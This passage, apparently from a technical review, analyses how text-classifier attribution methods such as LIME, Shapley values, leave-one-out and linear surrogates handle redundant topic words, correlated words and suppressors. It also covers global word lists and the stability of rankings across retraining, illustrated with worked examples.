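Scores derived for simple formulas do not hold exactly for neural classifiers, but they show which errors come from how a method is defined rather than from a badly trained model or too few samples.

### What LIME returns for rules about words

LIME recovers the weights of an additive classifier, as the complaint example showed. Mardaoui and Garreau also analyze rules that depend on which words are present. One of their rules returns 1 if a text contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". With $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ for the presence of the three words, the rule is

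$$g = z_1 + (1-z_1)\,z_2 z_3 = z_1 + z_2 z_3 - z_1 z_2 z_3$$

Because LIME's explanations add up, it is enough to know the scores for each product. A product of $p$ words equals 1 only if all of them are present. In a long text, and with equal weight on every thinned copy, LIME gives each word in the product about

$$\frac{6}{(p+1)(p+2)}$$

and every other word almost nothing. That makes 1 for a single word, 0.5 for each of two and 0.3 for each of three. "Food" therefore scores $1-0.3=0.7$, while "about" and "everything" score $0.5-0.3=0.2$ each. LIME's default weights change these figures but not their order. When Mardaoui and Garreau ran the standard software 100 times on a restaurant review with 35 distinct words, the scores matched their predictions. Their analysis leaves out the step in which the software chooses a few words to display.

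They conclude that LIME gives large scores to the words a rule uses and small scores to the rest. This is true of short rules like the one about "food", but it can fail when any one of many words can satisfy the rule, as is often the case with words from the same topic.

### Many words for one topic

A classifier that has learned a topic may need only one sign of it. Suppose that a complaint classifier recognizes $k$ words about air travel, such as "flight", "gate" and "boarding", and computes

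$$f = 0.2 + 0.6\,A + 0.2\,\text{rude}$$

where $A$ is 1 if the text contains at least one of the $k$ words and 0 otherwise. A text with all of them and "rude" gets an output of 1. Deleting every topic word lowers the output to 0.4, while deleting "rude" lowers it to 0.8. The classifier thus relies three times as much on the topic as on "rude".

Leave-one-out does not detect the topic when a text contains two or more topic words. Deleting any one of them leaves at least one other, so $A$ stays at 1 and the deleted word gets a score of 0.

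The Shapley value, with the empty text as the baseline, averages each word's effect on the output over all orders in which the words can be added. A topic word raises the output by 0.6 if it is added before all the other topic words, and otherwise has no effect. Each of the $k$ topic words is equally likely to be added first, so each scores $0.6/k$.

A linear model fitted to all possible thinned copies, with equal weight on each, gives a word the average output with it minus the average output without it. The two averages differ only because of copies in which the other $k-1$ topic words are missing. Those make up one in $2^{k-1}$ of all copies, so the score is

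$$\frac{0.6}{2^{\,k-1}}$$

LIME's sampler produces copies of the text with almost every word removed much more often than independent coin tosses would, but its default weights give those copies little influence. For ten topic words in a long text, Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas imply a score of about 0.027 per word without the weights and 0.004 with them.

| Topic words in the text | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Linear fit, equally likely subsets | LIME, default weights, long text |
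|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.004 |

"Rude" scores exactly or very nearly 0.2 in every cell of the table. With ten topic words, it ranks first under all four methods, although the topic matters three times as much as "rude" does. It already ranks first with three topic words under LIME and with four under Shapley values.

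Gradient methods divide in a similar way. If we replace $A$ with the smooth function $1-\prod_i(1-z_i)$, its slope at the full text is zero for every topic word, so a plain gradient gives them all zero attribution. Integrated gradients also counts the slope along the path from the empty text, which is positive until the path reaches the full text, and gives each topic word $0.6/k$, the same as the Shapley value.

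A reader who knew which words belonged to the topic could add their Shapley values to recover the classifier's reliance on it. Ten scores of 0.06 add up to 0.6, whereas the same sum is about 0.04 for LIME and 0 for leave-one-out. However, highlighting software does not normally group words by topic, and ten faint highlights look unimportant beside a dark one.

*MinShap* (2026) treats this property of Shapley values as a fault. In its example, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, $X_2$ influences $X_3$, and only $X_3$ directly influences the outcome. Once $X_3$ is known, $X_1$ and $X_2$ add no information about the outcome, yet both have positive Shapley values because they help when $X_3$ is missing. Someone choosing the smallest useful set of features would want them to score zero. But an auditor looking for a topic needs redundant words to keep their scores, because a method that gave them all zero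 would hide the whole topic.

Shapley values are also the same for a classifier that responds to any one of the ten words and one that responds only when all ten are present. In the second classifier, a topic word raises the output by 0.6 only if it is added last, which again happens in a tenth of all orders, so its score is again 0.06. However, deleting one of the ten words changes nothing in the first classifier but removes the topic's entire effect of 0.6 in the second.

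Real classifiers probably lie somewhere between this rule and an additive model. As Kumar and colleagues masked more of the typical words, the additional losses shrank, which suggests that those words were only partly interchangeable.

### A word the model ignores but the data tie to the topic

Redundancy leads to misses, and correlation between words can also lead to false alarms, depending on how a method fills in the words it treats as unknown. The Shapley calculation above assumed that unknown words are absent. In Lundberg and Lee's definition, they vary instead, and researchers disagree about how to average over them.

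Suppose that the classifier is

$$f = 0.2 + 0.6\,\text{flight}$$

and never uses "gate". In the company's data the two words always occur together, in half of the texts. The text to explain contains both, so its output is 0.8, compared with an average of 0.5.

Marginal (or interventional) Shapley values draw the unknown words from the data without regard to the known words, which breaks the correlation between the two. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values preserve this correlation by drawing the unknown words only from texts that contain the known ones.

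| Known words | Average output, marginal | Average output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| flight | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| gate | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| flight and gate | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The two versions differ only when "gate" is known and "flight" is not. In the marginal version, "flight" adds 0.3 in either order and "gate" adds 0, so the scores are 0.3 and 0. In the conditional version, if "gate" is present, "flight" must be too, so whichever word comes first adds 0.3 and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each word scores 0.15. If nine unused words always accompanied "flight", all ten words would score 0.03.

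Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue that the conditional version is wrong. They treat a program's inputs as causes of its output, regardless of the causal relations in the outside world. In their view, measuring an input's effect means setting it to a value while the other inputs vary as they normally do. Typing "gate" into the classifier's input does not add "flight", even though every real message that contains "gate" also contains "flight". The effect is therefore an average over the other inputs without conditioning on the one that was set, which is the marginal version.

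Lundberg and Lee assumed that features are independent, which let them replace conditional averages with marginal ones, but they intended this only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right ones to use, and that researchers who tried to improve on the approximation by modeling correlations between features made SHAP worse.

They also ran a test on smartphone motion data. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four measurements at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. They judged correctness against each coefficient times the measurement's distance from its average, and the marginal values came closer to this standard. But for a linear model this standard is the marginal Shapley value, so the result would not persuade anyone who rejects the marginal definition.

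In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that each version suits a different purpose. They trained a linear model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The conditional version still gave credit to body mass index because it correlates with the measurements the model did use. They think this could help reveal when a model depends on an excluded sensitive attribute through features correlated with it, although they note that a simple correlation analysis can do so too.

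Marginal values did better in one further experiment and conditional values did better in another. In the first, Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-ranked features with their average values. The predicted risk fell much further when the features were ranked by marginal values. In the second, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave importance to genes that the model did not use. Marginal values did about as well with a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours.

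For explaining the model itself, Chen and colleagues recommend the marginal version, which fits the auditor's question about "gate". Conditional values depend only on the classifier's outputs for texts that can occur in the data, so two classifiers that agree on all those texts get identical scores, whichever words they use. A classifier that uses only "flight", one that uses only "gate" and one that accepts either would all get conditional scores of 0.15 for each word. The marginal scores for "flight" and "gate" would be 0.3 and 0 for the first classifier, 0 and 0.3 for the second, and 0.15 each for the third. The difference matters for a message about a garden gate, where "gate" appears without "flight" and the classifiers would disagree.

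The main objection to marginal values is that they require the model's output on word combinations that never occur, such as "gate" without "flight". A neural network's output on such combinations may be nearly arbitrary, as Hase and colleagues argued about texts with words removed. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland defended conditional values for risk management because unrealistic combinations can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. The objection is serious if the goal is to learn how the model behaves on familiar data, but weaker if the concern is that topics will change, since the unfamiliar combinations are then the ones that matter.

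Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to the marginal version, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard and does not consider the marginal one. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) bases the choice on why the features are correlated. When they share a common cause, its causal version agrees with the marginal one. A message's topic is plausibly a common cause of "flight" and "gate", so the causal version would also give "gate" a score of 0.

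Most attribution software for text deletes words or replaces them with a fixed token instead of averaging over data. It does not use "gate" to fill in a missing "flight", so in this example leave-one-out and LIME give "flight" a score of 0.6 and "gate" a score of 0. Input marginalization fills each gap with what the context predicts, which preserves the correlation between the two words.

### Scores as evidence about the data

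Marginal scores of 0.3 for "flight" and 0 for "gate" describe the classifier correctly. But the two words predict complaints equally well in the data, so it would be wrong to conclude from the scores that complaints go with "flight" and not with "gate". Another training run might produce an equally accurate classifier that uses "gate" instead, which would reverse the scores.

This kind of mistake is common in business research. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME. About 42.5% treated the scores as evidence about relationships in the data, such as what makes hotel guests satisfied.

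To find out how often such conclusions would be right, Wang and colleagues simulated datasets in which they knew the true effect of every feature. They checked whether the scores gave the correct direction of each effect and ranked the features correctly by importance. The scores often looked accurate on average, but in some datasets they were far off, even when the model predicted well. An inaccurate model could not give reliable scores. Of the properties of the data, correlation between features contributed most to the errors, while interactions and other complications mattered little in practice.

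The second major cause was that many equally accurate models rely on different features. One check is therefore to train several such models and compare their explanations. Explanations that agreed were more likely to match the data, especially in how they ranked the features. Agreement between the models' predictions was less informative. Even so, Wang and colleagues recommend using the scores only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

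The simulations used tables of features, not text, and judged scores against the truth about the data, so a score can fail that test and still be faithful to the model. If one classifier's scores highlight "flight" and another's highlight "gate", removing either word from the training data and retraining is unlikely to remove the topic shortcut.

### Words that cancel noise

A suppressor is a feature that has no association with the label but still improves prediction, because it cancels noise in another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain the idea with two measurements. Let the label $z$ be 1 or −1, and let $\eta$ be noise unrelated to it:

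$$x_1 = z+\eta,\qquad x_2=\eta$$

On its own, $x_2$ predicts the label no better than chance. But a linear model with weights $(1,-1)$ computes $x_1-x_2=z$, which predicts the label perfectly. This model gives the suppressor $x_2$ a weight equal in magnitude to that of the informative feature $x_1$.

Wilming and colleagues then allow the noise in the two features to be imperfectly correlated. If $c$ is the correlation and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the sizes of the noise, the best linear classifier has weights in the ratio

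$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

The suppressor gets weight whenever the correlation is nonzero, and it can get more weight than the informative feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that give suppressors importance, including LIME, integrated gradients, and both marginal and conditional SHAP, although for Shapley values the result can depend on how the method treats unknown features. Computing the covariance between each feature and the model's output gives the suppressor, $x_2$, a value of zero.

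A text version, invented here as an illustration, might involve a travel company that sells flights and hotel rooms. Its contact form adds a line containing the word "delay" to every message about a flight, and customers who complain use the word once themselves. Half the messages on each subject are complaints. Subtracting the count of "flight" from the count of "delay" then identifies every complaint:

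| Message | "delay" | "flight" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about a flight | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Complaint about a hotel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other message about a flight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Other message about a hotel | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a complaint about a flight, deleting "flight" raises the output from 1 to 2, so leave-one-out gives the word a score of −1. Air passengers complain as often as hotel guests, but a reader could wrongly infer from this score that they complain less.

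Haufe and colleagues regard such scores as a failure of the method. They propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the label. Otherwise, they argue, a highlight cannot show that a model has learned a confound, because the model may be using the highlighted feature only to correct for something else. In their medical example, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally varies with age, so a good model uses age to adjust for this variation. A high score for age therefore does not mean that older people are more likely to have the disease.

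A model that uses a suppressor does rely on it. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model's decision from its relation to the target, and argues that importance should require the second. If importance means influence on the decision, the score of −1 for "flight" is correct. The score is also a useful warning, because if the company removed the line from its form, a complaint about a flight would contain "delay" and "flight" once each, and the classifier would miss it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) treats credit to suppressors as false positives, but that credit is correct as a description of the model.

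Still, Haufe and colleagues have a point about what "relying on" a feature means. In a model they describe, the suppressor cancels out so completely that the output is statistically independent of it. The same is true of the travel company's classifier, because changing a complaint about a flight into one about a hotel removes both "flight" and the extra "delay", and the output stays at 1. This classifier relies on a topic word even though it doesn't rely on the topic. The classifier with ten interchangeable words does rely on the topic, but not on any single word.

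Some researchers would avoid suppressors by scoring each feature separately, according to how well it predicts the label alone. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, object that this overlooks combinations. If a label depends on whether exactly one of two words is present, neither word may predict anything alone. Their method instead uses knowledge of what causes what. In their example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. Under ordinary Shapley values, a large breakfast appears to make diabetes less likely, because it could also explain high blood sugar. Martin and Haufe replace the observation of blood sugar with an intervention that sets it to a given value, and the breakfast's score falls to zero. The method requires a causal diagram, which would be very hard to draw for a vocabulary of thousands of words.

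### What a score reveals about a model's behavior

The calculations so far concern particular models, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

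The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a small interval around its present value. The user has two possibilities in mind, for example that the output stays flat or that it rises, and must decide between them from the scores alone. Let specificity be the probability of correctly keeping the first possibility, and sensitivity the probability of correctly switching to the second, each in the worst case over all models that behave that way. For any decision rule,

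$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

A coin toss that ignores the scores already achieves a sum of 1.

In the simplest case, a model with a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal $f(x)$ minus the average of $f$ over the baseline. Changing the model only away from $x$ can change that average and so give the score any value. A model that is flat near $x$ can therefore have the same score as one that is steep there.

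The proof requires two assumptions. The first is that the feature varies continuously around its current value, or at least takes more than a few distinct values, and that some of the baseline lies outside the interval. The second is that the set of possible models includes functions made of a few linear pieces. This is true of ordinary neural networks but not of linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer.

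A worst-case result may not apply to the models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result for a simple family of curves with a random coefficient. For these curves, the sign of the score gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests of whether a feature mattered locally or in which direction. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. They did not run experiments on text.

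The theorem does not directly cover deleting a word, because a word is either present or absent. Integrated gradients works with continuous embeddings, but users rarely want to know what happens if a word's embedding shifts slightly. For a text of one word, a complete method with the empty text as its baseline gives exactly the effect of deleting that word. But with several words, the Shapley value averages over many contexts and can hide the effect of a deletion, as it did for the classifiers that need any or all of ten topic words. Leave-one-out distinguishes these classifiers because it measures only the effect of deleting one word, which is 0 when any topic word is enough and 0.6 when all ten are needed. Similarly, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that questions about sufficiently small changes can be answered with a plain gradient but not reliably with SHAP or integrated gradients.

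They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false positives, whether ten pixels of a possible watermark affect a model whose output changes gradually. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For the classifier with ten interchangeable topic words, one extra run with all ten deleted would reveal the drop of 0.6, but only someone who already suspected those ten words would know to try it.

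## Global explanations: lists of words for a whole model

Finding words to test by reading highlights one text at a time is slow. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2022) adds that separate examples do not reveal general patterns in a model's behavior. A global explanation covers many texts at once, usually as a ranked list of words for each class.

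### Word counts that never consult the model

The word list that takes the least computation uses only the labeled data. Suppose "gate" appears in 50 of 100 complaints and in 10 of 100 other messages. The odds that the word appears are 1 to 1 for a complaint and 1 to 9 for any other message. The ratio of the odds is 9, and its logarithm, about 2.2, is the word's log-odds score. Kumar and colleagues used scores of this type to rank the words typical of each native language.

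A log-odds list describes the data. Every classifier trained on the company's messages would get the same list, including one that never uses "gate".

Counting the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels helps only a little. In *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023) use such a count as a baseline, scoring each word by the share of texts containing it that the model assigns to a given class. If "gate" and "flight" always appear together, they get the same score even if the classifier uses only "flight". These lists are good for finding words the model may rely on, but they can't show which of them it does rely on.

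### A few representative texts

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed SP-LIME, which picks a small number of texts for a person to read along with their LIME highlights. Let $W_{ij}$ be the absolute LIME weight of word $j$ in text $i$, or 0 if the explanation leaves the word out. The importance of a word over all texts is

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

and the coverage of a set of texts $V$ is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of its explanations:

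$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\big]\; I_j$$

Finding the set with the highest coverage is computationally hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the text that increases coverage most. This guarantees at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

Take four messages with these weights:

| Message | flight | gate | rude | room | Coverage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
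| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.72 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 1.72 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Importance $I_j$ | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.32 | |

A reader with time for two messages gets message 1 (or 3, which ties with it) and then message 4. Message 4 has the lowest coverage alone, but it adds 0.95, while message 2 adds only "rude" and message 3 adds nothing. Avoiding repetition saves the reader time but hides that three of the four messages are about flights. And if LIME gives a topic word almost no weight in any text, as it does when ten topic words are interchangeable, covering that word adds little to the selection's score. *ExplainReduce* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) also reduces a large set of local explanations to a small representative one.

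A person who reads a few explanations will normally draw a conclusion about the whole model. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, measured how often such conclusions hold. They computed SHAP scores for a RoBERTa classifier of film-review sentences. In one sentence the word "memorable" scored 0.48, which might suggest that the model gives high scores to strongly positive words in general. They turned this into a rule: any word more positive than "memorable", according to the sentiment ratings in the dataset, scores between 0.48 and 1. They then evaluated the rule with three measures:

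- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies, here 1.6%.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range, here 3.1%.
- Sharpness is the probability that a randomly chosen word's score falls outside the range, here 99.8%.

The rule predicts a narrow range of scores and is almost always wrong. To make it hold 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which includes about 71% of all word scores anyway. They also tested whether the model ignores stop words such as "the". A rule predicting that these words score between −0.05 and 0.05 held only 64% of the time.

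They then imitated common practice by deriving rules from 1, 10 or 30 explanations, chosen at random or by the SP-LIME procedure. With ten explanations, only one combination of rule and method had a validity above 80% on new sentences. SP-LIME's selections contained a wider variety of words but underrepresented common ones, so the resulting rules were generally less valid.

Zhou and colleagues used 300 sentences and about three hours of work to write nine rules that together covered every word. The rules had a validity of 89.4% on new sentences, compared with roughly 75% for a random baseline. One rule concerned people's names, which in film reviews are mostly topic words. To reach 91% validity, it needed a range so wide that about 72% of all word scores fell inside it. A few faint highlights on actors' names are therefore weak evidence that a sentiment classifier ignores names.

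### Adding up and averaging scores

Software can also combine the scores from every text into one number per word. For SHAP, this is often the mean absolute score. *Summarize with Caution* (Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) calls such summaries "makeshift" because the local methods were not designed to give a global view.

Taking absolute values before averaging keeps scores with opposite signs from canceling, but it discards the direction of the effect. Suppose that "small" raises the probability of a complaint by 0.3 in messages about airplane seats and lowers it by 0.3 in messages about family-run hotels. With 100 messages of each kind, the signed average is 0, the same as for a word with no effect. The absolute average is 0.3, which shows that the word matters but not that its effect depends on the topic. With 300 messages about seats and 100 about hotels, the signed average would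 be 0.15, even though the model is the same.

Averaging absolute values also keeps noise from canceling out. If a word the model doesn't use is equally likely to score 0.02 or −0.02 in each text, the average of its signed scores approaches 0 over many texts, but the average of their absolute values stays at 0.02.

Averages and sums favor different words. Mor and colleagues explain why using the Anchors method, which they apply to single words. Let $A^+(w)$ be the number of times word $w$ is an anchor by itself in texts that the model assigns to a class, and $A^-(w)$ the number of times it occurs in those texts without being one. The SP-LIME formula, the square root of $A^+$, ranks words in the same order as $A^+$ itself. *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) instead proposed the average, which here is $A^+/(A^++A^-)$.

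Mor and colleagues' own score assumes that the method sometimes marks ordinary words by mistake. It subtracts a word's share of all non-anchors from its share of all anchors. With the setting they used, in which half of the marked words are mistakes, the formula before a smoothing step that preserves the ranking is

$$q(w)=2\,\frac{A^+(w)}{\sum_{v} A^+(v)}-\frac{A^-(w)}{\sum_{v} A^-(v)}$$

Suppose that a set of complaints contains 2,000 anchors and 20,000 other words:

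| Word | Occurrences | Times an anchor | Average | Corrected score $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 2,100 | 100 | 0.05 | 0 |
| flight | 200 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.074 |
| Gatwick | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.001 |

"The" ranks first by count because it is so frequent that even a small error rate produces many anchors for it. "Gatwick" ranks first by average, but that average is based on a single text. "Flight" ranks first by the corrected score.

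Real lists show the same pattern. Mor and colleagues trained a classifier to detect spam among Amazon reviews of toys. For the non-spam class, the count ranked "not", "but", "it" and "the" highest, while the average ranked "narrower", "tipping", "expanding" and "mouths" highest. The corrected list had "disappointment", "broke" and "waste" among its first ten words, though it still began with "not" and "but". The NormLIME method (*NormLime*, 2019) averages a word's absolute weights over only the explanations that use it, so one extreme weight can also put a rare word near the top.

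The correction does not solve the problem of topic words that occur together. The classifier described earlier labels a text a complaint if it contains any one of ten words about air travel. A text might contain all ten, along with "luggage", which the classifier ignores. If "luggage" is fixed and every other word has an even chance of being replaced by something neutral, the label changes only when all ten topic words disappear, which happens on average once in 1,024 variations. "Luggage" therefore counts as an anchor. If it occurs mainly in texts like this one, it will rarely be a non-anchor, and its corrected score will be high. Lopardo and colleagues' guarantee against such false anchors does not apply here, because it concerns a search that starts with no words fixed. In this text, that search would stop before fixing any, because the label already stays the same in nearly all variations.

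To compare the lists, Mor and colleagues deleted the top words one after another from every text that contained them and averaged the drop in the probability of the class. The list based on the average did worst, while the one based on the plain count did about as well as the one based on the corrected score, even though it included function words. Mor and colleagues prefer the corrected lists because they find them more useful to read, which is partly a judgment of plausibility.

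Some topic words on these lists do affect the model. In a sentiment classifier for tweets about the coronavirus, "hand" ranked first for the positive class, mainly because of tweets about hand sanitizer. Adding the sentence "I bought hand sanitizers" to tweets with the opposite label lowered accuracy by 44%, while the same sentence without "hand" lowered it by 2%. In a toy-review classifier, "Christmas" was among the top ten words for spam, possibly because of how or when the reviews were collected.

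Aggregating explanations requires computing one for each text, so the computation grows with the number of texts. At LIME's default of 5,000 model runs per text, 10,000 texts require 50 million runs. Mor and colleagues needed almost two days to apply the released Anchors software to 10,000 texts. Improving the code cut this to a little over an hour, and stopping early or accepting less precise scores made it up to 30 times faster still.

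### Separate lists for separate contexts

If a word's effect depends on what the text is about, separate lists may describe the model better than a single one. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues*, using classifiers that detect whether a customer in a dialogue is a person or a chatbot. One dataset had dialogues about hotel bookings, and the other had dialogues about travel.

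They divided each customer message into dialogue acts, such as stating the preferred area for a hotel, and computed attribution scores for its words and phrases. They then built a list of important features for each act and class. To explain a new message, they combined the lists for the acts it contained. For comparison, they built one global list from all messages. They ranked features both with Mor and colleagues' score and with log-odds. Here, the log-odds compared words that counted toward "chatbot" with words that counted toward "human", so the lists did depend on the model.

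Deleting up to 20 words from the combined lists lowered the model's confidence more than deleting the same number from the global list. The difference was significant at the 5% level for both datasets, both classes and both ways of ranking. Part of the advantage probably comes from overlap, because a list for the acts in a message is more likely to contain words from that message, and deleting an absent word changes nothing. Yuan and colleagues suggest that low overlap explains the weaker results for messages classified as human, whose wording varies more.

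They also suggest that longer texts could be grouped by topic. The word "small" in the earlier example would then score 0.3 on the list for airplane seats and −0.3 on the list for hotels. However, grouping by topic would not reveal a topic shortcut by itself. If nearly all messages about flights are complaints, the useful comparison is between the flight list and the others.

### A linear student

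A linear student is a bag-of-words model trained to copy a larger model's predictions. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, built one for a BERT classifier of genuine and fake hotel reviews:

1. They downloaded about 13,700 hotel reviews in addition to the 1,600 in the original dataset.
2. They ran BERT on the new reviews and recorded its predictions. They did not need to know which reviews were really fake.
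3. They trained a linear model to predict BERT's output from the words in each review.
4. They listed the 20 words with the largest weights for each class.

The student model's predictions matched BERT's on 88.2% of the downloaded reviews. The lists helped people edit reviews to change BERT's predictions, but LIME's highlights did not.

A student can find a topic even when highlights on single texts miss it. Suppose that a classifier outputs 0.8 if a message contains any of ten words about air travel and 0.2 otherwise, and that every message about air travel contains exactly three of them, in varying combinations. Leave-one-out gives each topic word a score of 0 in every message, so the average over thousands of messages is also 0. But a student with an intercept of 0.2 and a weight of 0.2 on each topic word reproduces every output exactly, since three words add 0.6 to the intercept. All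 ten words then appear on the student's list.

The same ability to learn from correlations can produce false alarms. In the earlier example, the classifier $0.2+0.6\,\text{flight}$ ignores "gate". If the two words always occur together in the student's training texts, a student with a weight of 0.3 on each matches the classifier perfectly on those texts. The common training penalty on large weights favors this solution, because $0.3^2+0.3^2=0.18$ is less than $0.6^2=0.36$. "Gate" would then appear on the list with the same weight as "flight".

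A few texts that contain only one of the two words may not be enough to expose the error. If 500 of 1,000 messages contain both words, 490 contain neither, and 10 mention only a garden gate, a student that uses "gate" and ignores "flight" still agrees with the classifier on 99% of them. High agreement therefore does not show that the student uses the same words as the classifier. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) similarly prove that a rule-based explanation can match a model's predictions perfectly and still omit the features that make the model untrustworthy, if other features carry the same information. In their example, a classifier for bail decisions uses race and gender, but its explanation mentions neither.

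One precaution when training a student on text is to include texts from other sources, or edited copies in which two suspect words appear separately. The student would then have to learn which of the two changes the classifier's output.

### Topics and concepts instead of words

An explanation that used units larger than the word could also combine ten weakly highlighted words into one strong item. Ebert and colleagues group the highlights of many texts into clusters. Other methods look for patterns in the numbers that a neural network computes internally. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library that does this. The library splits the classifier into two parts and records the first part's output for many texts. It then finds recurring patterns in these outputs, called concepts. It labels each concept, either with the words or texts that activate it most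 or with a description from a language model. Finally, it estimates how much each concept contributes to each class, for instance from gradients.

If the classifier represents air travel as a single concept, one score can capture its reliance on the whole topic. But the concept's label needs the same caution as a word list, because messages that activate the concept will contain both "flight" and "gate", even if only "flight" triggers it.

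In *ProToMEx*, Georgara, Valoor and Ramchurn (2026) instead use a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They generate many inputs, label them with the classifier, and turn each input into a document whose "words" are its feature values and predicted label. The explanation of a class is the set of topics in which its label has a high probability. They tested the method only on tables, not on text. In real messages, the topic model would group "gate" with "flight" because they occur together, so the explanation would show what the messages labeled as complaints are about, but not which words the classifier needs to label them.

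### Whether a ranking survives retraining

All these lists describe one trained model, and training it again may change which of several related words it uses. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of correlated features can have all of the following properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
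- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: for any two features, the ranking puts one above the other. (This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which concerned what the scores add up to.)

The proof assumes only that, for any two features in a correlated group, some training run scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Suppose one classifier scores "flight" above "gate" and another does the opposite. A complete ranking must put one of the two words first, say "flight". If the ranking is stable, it also puts "flight" first for the second classifier. But to be faithful to that classifier, it must put "gate" first, which is a contradiction.

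Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the contradiction follows almost immediately from the assumption. The practical question is how often retraining reverses a ranking. If two features are interchangeable in training, each comes first in half of all runs, so two runs rank them differently half the time. On breast cancer data, the closely related measurements perimeter and area had a flip rate of 48%, close to this figure.

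Their remedy is to train many models with different random seeds, average each feature's mean absolute SHAP score over them, and report a tie when the difference is too small to distinguish from noise. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between two features' average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference from model to model, the number of models needed is about

$$M=2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

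If the standard deviation is three times the difference, 25 models are needed. Caraker and colleagues report that using 25 or more brings the flip rate below 1%. As the difference approaches zero, the required number of models grows without limit, and the only stable answer is a tie.

Word scores averaged over training runs no longer describe a single classifier. If half of the runs produce a classifier that gives "flight" a score of 0.3 and "gate" a score of 0, and the other half do the reverse, both words average 0.15. This average is useful for finding out which words the training data might teach a model to use, but it is misleading for someone auditing a finished classifier that uses only "flight".

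Caraker and colleagues also ran a test on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts from online discussion groups. They represented the posts by TF-IDF scores for at most 1,000 words and trained 50 models with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. The top-ranked word was unstable in 60% of documents, and the top three were unstable in 91%. Yet the average rank correlation between models was 0.905, where 1 means identical rankings. Only two pairs of words had a flip rate above 10%.

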